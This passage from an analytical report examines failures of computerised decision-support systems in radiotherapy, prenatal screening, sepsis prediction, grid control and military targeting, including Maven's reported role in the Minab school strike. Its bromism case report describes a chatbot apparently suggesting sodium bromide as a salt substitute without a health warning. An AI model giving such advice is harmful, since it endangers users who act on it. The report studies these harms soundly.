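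An underdose is hard to detect because it causes no burns. If a patient's tumour grows back, a doctor looking at that patient alone cannot tell whether the underdose was the cause, because some tumours grow back even after a full dose. The physicist who had made the mistake in 1982 found it in December 1991. The hospital made it public two months later, when two of its cancer specialists wrote to the surviving patients.

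According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1992), a government inspector examined the circumstances, two outside doctors reviewed every case, and an independent inquiry under Sir Peter Baldwin looked into how the error had happened. These investigations left no real doubt about the cause. Early reports put the number of patients at 989, and a later count put it at 1,045. The harm is even less certain. Ceefax's *Call for radiotherapy review in UK* (1994), a page from the BBC's teletext news service, reported that nobody had ever established whether anyone died from the underdosing. To establish this for a particular patient, doctors would have to know whether the tumour would have returned after a full dose. Lawyers for 95 victims and relatives eventually agreed a settlement of £2 million, as reported in The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder*, though this does not show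 whether the underdosing caused any deaths.

### Panama: a shortcut that doubled the dose

Staff at Panama's Instituto Oncológico Nacional took months to find the cause of radiation overdoses, even though overdoses injure people visibly. The hospital treated pelvic cancers with beams from four sides and placed shielding blocks in each beam to protect healthy tissue. Staff traced the outline of each block with a device that fed its coordinates into the planning system, which calculated the dose and treatment time. The system's option for mapping the dose across the body accepted at most four blocks per beam, but some patients with cervical cancer were treated with five.

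The physicists first left the smallest of the five blocks out of the calculation. The program then counted scattered radiation from tissue that the omitted block was shielding, so the patient received a few per cent less than the prescribed dose. The physicists understood and accepted this error, but considered the method unsatisfactory.

In August 2000 the staff began entering all the blocks as if they were one, by tracing a loop around the inner edges and then a second loop around the outer edges. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that the program accepted the data when the operator traced both loops in the same direction, but calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have been. The time was essentially correct when the loops were traced in opposite directions. Nobody had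 written the method down, so staff traced the loops both ways. The method was also quicker than entering the blocks one at a time, and they began using it for patients who had only four.

The program had no rule for rejecting the input and displayed no warning. Its diagram of the blocks looked the same as when the operator had entered them correctly. The manual gave the limit of four blocks but did not explain how to trace their outlines. This is the fourth failure on the working party's list, an input that nobody expected.

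In November 2000 the hospital's doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and they asked the physicists to check the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong. The hospital routinely double-checked patients' charts, but not the treatment times, because everyone assumed the computer had calculated them correctly. More patients developed symptoms in December. The physicists began searching for the cause in February 2001 and found it in March. Measurements in a tank of water, which stands in for a patient's body, confirmed it.

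Outside audits did not prevent the overdoses either. IAEA auditors visited in February 1999, and another audit took place in February 2001, during the overdoses. The second audit tested the planning system with an open beam, a wedge-shaped filter and a single block, and the measured doses were within 2.1 per cent of those prescribed. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering several blocks, and without written procedures they could not discover it. The Panamanian regulator had been requesting the department's quality assurance manuals since 1997.

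The IAEA counted 28 patients treated under the modified method. Eight had died by the time its team arrived at the end of May 2001, and the team judged that radiation had probably contributed to at least five of those deaths. One patient appeared to have died of cancer, and there was too little information to decide about the other two. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal. This was a catastrophic error by the definition used here, and the clearest one in medicine from this period.

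The explanation is good but incomplete. Consultants from the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas reproduced the error in April 2001. They suspected that the program failed to account for scattered radiation when someone entered the data in a certain way, but reported that "no full explanation could be found". The IAEA team then ran tests and established which ways of tracing the blocks gave wrong times. A hospital that knew this could avoid the fault without knowing which lines of the program were responsible.

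Panama's planning system supplied a number that trained staff acted on. It did not control the beam, unlike the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. A physicist with a calculator could have shown that the planning system's number was about double what it should have been.

### Sheffield: the wrong age

The laboratory at Sheffield's Northern General Hospital screened blood samples from pregnant women at nine hospitals. Its program, PathLAN, used the blood results and the woman's age, weight and length of pregnancy to estimate the chance that the baby had Down's syndrome. Doctors offered women whose estimated risk was high an amniocentesis, a much more reliable test that carries a slight risk of miscarriage.

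From 4 January to 24 May 2000 the program calculated the women's ages incorrectly because of the millennium bug. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) traces the bug to the habit of storing years as two digits. (He is not the Thomas who reviewed the Boden Report.) A program that records 1964 as 64 and 2000 as 00 may calculate a 36-year-old woman's age as −64. Age is the main factor in the risk of Down's syndrome, so the error affected older women most.

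About 4,000 women took the test in those months, and the laboratory told 154 of them they were at low risk when they were at high risk. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) describes the case of one of them, Debra Royston. When she was 17 weeks pregnant, a letter put her risk at 1 in 570. The recalculated figure was 1 in 150, and by then an amniocentesis carried a greater risk of miscarriage because the baby was bigger.

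The official report, published in September 2001, identified 150 wrong results. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The women lost information they had sought and time to decide what to do with it, though nobody can be sure what each would have decided. The software also changed the advice they received while leaving each doctor's decision looking reasonable, since a doctor has no reason to offer amniocentesis to a woman with a low-risk result.

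Staff noticed that the results looked odd, but they thought the mix of women being tested had changed. The program had worked without trouble for a decade, and the official report blamed the service's earlier success for "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". It was also hard to tell what a normal result looked like. When a national quality scheme sent laboratories identical test results for imaginary patients, different programs produced risk estimates far enough apart to reverse the advice about amniocentesis. No other British hospital used PathLAN for this purpose, so Sheffield could not compare its figures with another user's.

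Both newspaper reports say a routine audit found the error, but Thomas credits a health visitor in Yorkshire who noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with Down's syndrome. The audit is more likely, because the affected women were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the error was discovered, so few if any of their babies could have been born.

### Epic's sepsis model: many alerts, few useful ones

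Epic, an American company that sells electronic medical records, supplied a machine-learning model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test that compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

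The NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, summarised the results, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. The model issued alerts in 18 per cent of the stays, or about 6,900, but identified only 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. Its positive predictive value, the share of stays with alerts that involved sepsis, was therefore about 12 per cent, so a clinician would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions also reports a sensitivity of 33 per cent, the share of sepsis cases that the model identified, and a specificity of 83 per cent, the share of other stays for which it issued no alert.

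A more general measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, which they called substantially worse than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed in only about 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, judging by whether the clinicians had given antibiotics in time. Most of its correct alerts were for patients already being treated.

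Part of the discrepancy comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that its definition was imprecise and was not the one that mattered to patients. A model can therefore pass its developer's test and still perform worse than a hospital expects, even if the software has no bugs. Because the model was proprietary, the researchers could not examine it fully to see what else might have contributed.

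The study did not show that the model caused any deaths. A missing alert harms a patient only if staff did not recognise the sepsis themselves and would have acted on the alert, and the study did not measure how often that happened. False alarms also take up staff time and may teach staff to ignore true ones. The medical news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures are for the old version and provide little evidence about the new version's accuracy.

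### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence on AI in medicine comes from adverse-event reports, and most of it is not backed by an inquiry like the one in Panama. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined the reports on roughly 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for assessing whether such devices were safe and effective.

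In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Before TruDi's maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured. The company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports showed only that surgeons had been using the system when something went wrong.

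The rise is a good reason to investigate, but the reports cannot settle the dispute. They do not give the number of operations, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the same risk per operation would produce ten times as many reports. Publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. A report that a surgeon damaged an artery does not establish whether the screen showed the instrument in the wrong place or, if it did, whether the new software was responsible.

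A low number of reports is also weak evidence that a device is safe, because somebody has to notice an injury and suspect the device before reporting it. In North Staffordshire, nobody did either for nine years. The Michigan study used the hospital's records to find 1,709 sepsis cases in which the software gave no alert. A doctor treating one of those patients would have seen a case of sepsis and probably had no reason to report the software.

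Chatbots mostly fall outside this system, since general-purpose ones are not on the FDA's list of devices. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger and colleagues, is one of the best-known individual case reports of harm. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks while doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

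The doctors could not obtain his conversation with the chatbot. When they put a similar question to an older version of the chatbot, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not establish what the chatbot told him. He may have asked about cleaning, for which bromide can be a reasonable substitute, or ignored a caution. A case report can show that harm occurs, but not how often it occurs or how many people the same chatbots have helped.

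### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented industrial failure is the power cut of 14 August 2003, which spread from Ohio across eight American states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity. Overgrown trees caused the first critical lines to fail. Faults in two computer systems, at two organisations, then kept the people in charge from understanding what was happening.

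Operators in a power grid control room depend on an energy management system, which collects readings from switches and sensors across the grid and raises an alarm when something important changes. Some organisations also use a state estimator, which combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network to calculate voltages and flows everywhere, including places without sensors. A contingency analysis then removes one line or generator at a time from the model and calculates whether the rest could carry the load. If not, the operators are supposed to adjust the grid within 30 minutes so that it can withstand that loss.

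The state estimator belonged to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability for several utilities, including FirstEnergy in Ohio. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the estimator failed. At about 12:15 its results stopped matching the measurements because the model treated an Indiana line as in use when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and got a good result at 13:00. He had switched off the estimator's automatic five-minute trigger to work on the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

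Somebody noticed at about 14:40 and restarted it, but it failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had hit a tree at 14:02, and the model had no automatic link to that line's status either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. About twenty minutes later they telephoned the neighbouring grid organisation and learned that it was out of service. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and the tools were fully automatic by 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable part of the blackout began.

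Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41. The system moved its programs to a backup server, as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

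Most of the system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to other organisations. FirstEnergy's operators could have worked without alarms by checking the screens one after another, but nothing was set up to warn them that the alarms had stopped, so they took silence to mean that the grid was in order. The penicillin program similarly treated a drug as safe if no rule excluded it.

The Harding–Chamberlin line then failed at 15:05 while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, because a tree had grown into the space beneath it. Other lines took on its power, grew hotter and sagged. Hanna–Juniper touched a tree at 15:32, and Star–South Canton failed for good at 15:41 after touching trees several times that afternoon.

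The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned FirstEnergy's control room at 14:32 about a brief failure on the Star–South Canton line. The operator had no alarm or log entry for it and dismissed the information. A nuclear plant, MISO and FirstEnergy's own field staff called later. The company's computer staff also knew more than its operators, because the failing servers had paged them automatically. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from the diagnostics that every program was running, and believed they had fixed the problem. However, the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not check with the control room. An operator finally told them about the alarms at 15:42. They discussed a complete restart but decided against it because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious.

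Working computers might have prevented the blackout. The investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found that it could have survived any one of them. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, either of two of those failures would have immediately overloaded other lines. A working estimator could therefore have revealed the danger about an hour before the collapse. But after the Hanna–Juniper line failed, the only effective remedy was to cut off many customers around Cleveland, and nobody knows whether a computer's warning would have led the operators to do so in time.

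### Eight weeks to find a bug

The investigators soon knew that the alarms had failed, but not why. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the manufacturer, GE Energy, assigned about six people to search roughly a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. Some people suspected Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading three days before the blackout, although it could not have infected the system, which did not run on Windows.

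About eight weeks after the blackout, the team traced the alarm failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Because the processes had to coincide within a few milliseconds, simply rerunning the program was unlikely to reproduce the failure. The engineers inserted delays to lengthen that window, fed in alarms, and eventually reproduced the failure in their Florida laboratory.

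GE had recorded more than three million hours of operation without seeing this fault, and its manager Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, blamed manufacturers for ignoring established research on designing reliable software. The two positions are compatible, because a design that prevents two processes from writing to the same data has no such fault for testing to find. FirstEnergy said its alarm program had failed before, though never in this way. The company was not running the latest version of the system and had already decided to replace it.

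This bug was only one of the blackout's causes. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the reliability council for the North American grid, objected to blaming the bug alone and argued that the causes lay in what people and organisations did or failed to do. People had decided how often to cut the trees and had built an alarm system that gave no warning when it failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force likewise listed poor understanding of the grid and inadequate tree-trimming among the causes. Still, events would have unfolded differently without the software fault, because FirstEnergy's operators would have heard an alarm when each line failed.

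The programs in Ohio followed instructions that people had written, so the case is only indirect evidence about learned systems in control rooms. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 isn't direct evidence either, because ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, traced it to a cascade of excessive voltages, not to bad advice from a learned system.

### What the cases have in common

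In every case, the system's output passed through doctors, physicists or operators before it caused harm, so a rule against unsupervised systems would not have applied. These supervisors also had, or could have obtained, information that contradicted the computer. In Panama it was a hand calculation, in Ohio the telephone calls, and in Sheffield the odd run of results. They mostly lacked a reason to trust that information over a system that had usually been right.

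Investigators found it easier to establish causes than harm. They identified the main fault in every case except the sepsis model, where the dispute over definitions explains only part of the poor performance. This is encouraging, but these cases include only failures that somebody noticed and then studied in detail, often with official powers, and nobody investigates wrong outputs that go undetected.

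| Case | What was wrong | Unnoticed for | Who noticed | Harm | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire, 1982–1991 | Staff repeated a correction already in the plan | 9 years | The physicist who made the error | About 1,000 underdosed; deaths unknown | Yes |
| Panama, 2000–2001 | Program accepted block outlines it could not handle | 7 months | Doctors saw symptoms; physicists found the error | 28 patients; at least 5 deaths probably due to radiation | Trigger yes, full mechanism uncertain |
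| Sheffield, 2000 | Program miscalculated women's ages | Over 4 months | Routine audit, on most accounts | About 150 wrongly told they were at low risk | Yes |
| Epic sepsis model, 2021 study | Few cases caught, many false alarms | At least 2 years | University researchers | Not measured | Partly |
| FirstEnergy alarms, 2003 | Alarm program stalled silently | Almost 90 minutes in the control room | Operators, after outside calls | Contributed to a blackout affecting 50 million | Yes, after 8 weeks |
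| MISO state estimator, 2003 | Trigger left off, then outdated line data | About 100 minutes for the trigger | MISO staff | Early warnings lost before the same blackout | Yes |

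## How have military decision support systems failed?

The hospitals and utilities had hours, and sometimes years, to check their computers' output, but military staff may have only minutes to check a warning that missiles are on their way.

### False warnings of attack, 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command in Colorado wrongly showed a mass attack on the United States by submarine-launched missiles. Fighters took off in case bombers were coming too. Officers ended the alert after six minutes, having checked with the radar and satellite stations that supplied the computers and found that none had detected a missile. According to Borenstein's article, the command would have notified the president if the alert had lasted another minute. A Senate committee reported in October 1980 that simulated data from the war-game tape had entered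 the live system by mistake.

The next false alarm came in the early hours of 3 June 1980, when displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault was in a device that passed messages from Colorado to the other command posts. To show that the line was working, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar had begun turning some of the zeros into twos. The messages carried no check digits, which would have let the receiving computers detect the change.

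This time the officers had several reasons for doubt. The numbers kept changing without any pattern, different command posts saw different attacks, and the sensors had again detected nothing. Engineers left the equipment running in the same configuration, and when the fault recurred on 6 June they traced it to the chip.

In both cases the officers rejected the warning long before anyone understood the fault. The error arose between the sensors and the screens, so the officers could check the warning independently against the sensors' own readings. At Thule in 1960 the radar itself had picked up real echoes, and the check took two or three times as long.

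### What the Vincennes displayed and what its crew concluded

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew, and the captain decided whether to fire. Aegis also recorded its data, so Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recording with what people in the control room had reported to one another.

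| | Aegis recording | Reports in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet at the end | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and had not moved it as the airliner flew away, so the equipment may have picked up a military plane on the runway.

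The supposed descent is harder to explain. The large screens showed each aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude from a small display, remember it, and compare it with the next reading. The investigators suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. Later analysts pointed to a change in track numbers. During the flight, Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the descending aircraft instead of the airliner. Both explanations could be true, and the recording cannot show what each person was thinking.

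The Navy concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The radar and the stored data had, but the displays were also part of the design, and they required the crew to do subtraction during a gunfight. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer did warn him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

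In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the software itself misidentified friendly aircraft. Patriot classifies approaching objects partly by their speed and flight path. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were the target and fired, killing both airmen. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar, injuring no one. On 2 April, a Patriot misclassified an American Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

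The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they had to cover many different models. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

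Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, but the battery received no answer it recognised from the Tornado. The board considered a power failure in the transponder the most likely cause, but could not prove it.

In the Navy case, it is not clear that anyone decided to fire. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer saw an apparent missile and ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", and the system then fired. In Scharre's account, people were supervising the battery but did not realise that their order would let it fire.

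A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later examined Patriot's performance in the war. In its published summary, the task force criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched few missiles, and Patriot engaged only nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

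When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. Suppose Patriot mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it will produce about four false missile warnings and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings will be wrong. Crews were trained to expect hundreds of real missiles, in which case they would have had good reason to trust the warnings, but with only nine, that trust was misplaced. The task force recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions.

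### Lavender and the Gospel

Aegis and Patriot track objects in the sky, whereas Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly propose people and buildings to attack. Most public information about the Israeli systems comes from anonymous officers, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) summarises the main claims. The Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have added only a stamp of approval. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

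The journalist Yuval Abraham first reported on Lavender in the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 10 per cent were wrong, and then approved the system for wide use. Some of those wrongly marked had only a loose connection to Hamas or none. Others, such as police and civil defence workers, had communication patterns similar to those of fighters.

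If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. The rate may also have changed after the check, because the officers said commanders moved the threshold for who counted as a Hamas operative. No one has published an error rate for the analysts who did this work before, so we can't tell whether Lavender was less accurate than they were. But with 20 seconds per name, the reviewers can't have caught many of its errors.

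The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said such systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that a target is lawful. The sample and its results would help settle what Lavender did and how carefully people reviewed its output, but neither is public.

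### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

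Sources disagree on the death toll. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. This is the best count available because it comes from a body set up to investigate and is not an early estimate. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 had died, while Iranian state media, according to KEYT, reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. American outlets have used figures from at least 165, in Michigan Public (2026), to about 180, in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so someone may have confused the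 two.

The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door, and only the United States used Tomahawks in the war. The UN mission also concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

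The main error came from an old record. According to the officials, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied data that labelled the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used it to create the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery. As of March, the investigators did not know why nobody had done so.

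Later reports suggest that warnings existed and people missed or bypassed them. A July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to public reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times article, reports that the military missed a note recording that the building was a school, and that the DIA's target database had flaws and its replacement was delayed. The DIA did not directly address these claims and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. If so, the right information was in the system,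 as it was on the Vincennes.

#### The role of Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials described using it to identify the most important targets and help select weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

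In March, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing people involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed their team's role.

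The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officials in March discussed where the error came from, and nobody has suggested that Maven invented the record. Bloomberg's sources described what happened next, when the software turned a wrong record into a recommendation and people treated the recommendation as more reliable than the record behind it. The headline of the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) therefore goes too far, and the newsletter itself lists overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

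It is much harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The military has made the same kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. The Minab record would have been wrong whichever program displayed it. But people who spend hours compiling a target list have more chances to notice a sports field than people who receive the list in minutes.

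Speed mattered to the campaign as a whole, but the pace of the attack does not show how long anyone spent on the school. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Kaine's letter, however, describes the targets for the initial strikes as preselected, so staff may have had weeks to check them, which would make the failure to do so harder to excuse.

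More automation might also have helped. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. This check needs no advanced AI and might well have flagged the school. But it would only have worked if staff had heeded it more than they reportedly heeded the existing alerts.

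David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, told a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He did not claim to have seen the review, but Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a human decision. On this evidence, Maven was not unsupervised. It is not known whether staff could realistically have rejected its recommendations with the time and information they had.

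The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it directed an attack at a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding does not depend on which software the planners used.

An American general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike. Members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent (2026). An official told KEYT's source that the delay was needed to examine failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. Until the findings are public, the claim that staff relied too heavily on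 Maven rests on anonymous sources who seem well placed to know, but whose accounts outsiders can't check against the evidence.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous to civilians overall. In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of many strikes, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). It compares the two years before American forces in Somalia received early software from Project Maven with the two years after. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme behind the later Smart System, and its early software searched drone video for people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* dates the software's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

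Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
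| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The increase in strikes could itself be an effect of Maven, since the programme was meant to find more targets and find them faster.

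The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The proportions in the table correspond to roughly 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153. With numbers this small, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Other changes in 2017 make the causes even harder to separate. Before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. The War Horse reports an earlier loosening of the rules in 2016, under President Obama, and cites Airwars' count of 19 strikes that year. If the study counted strikes the same way, most of its 64 pre-Maven strikes took place in 2017, so the increase had begun before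 Maven arrived.

The counts are uncertain. At the end of 2025, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting incidents with fair evidence or official confirmation. The American military had confirmed five. The study's minimum for four of those years is 104, which exceeds Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so it presumably includes weaker reports or later revisions. The uncertainty matters less if Airwars applied the same standard before and after December 2017, but journalists and local monitors may have paid closer attention as the strikes increased.

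Above all, nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The study compares periods when the software was and was not available, so a strike in 2018 counts as "after" even if nobody used the software. The military may not know either. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets that night. A spokesperson later told Airwars that there was no indication that AI was used in the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the officer had meant.

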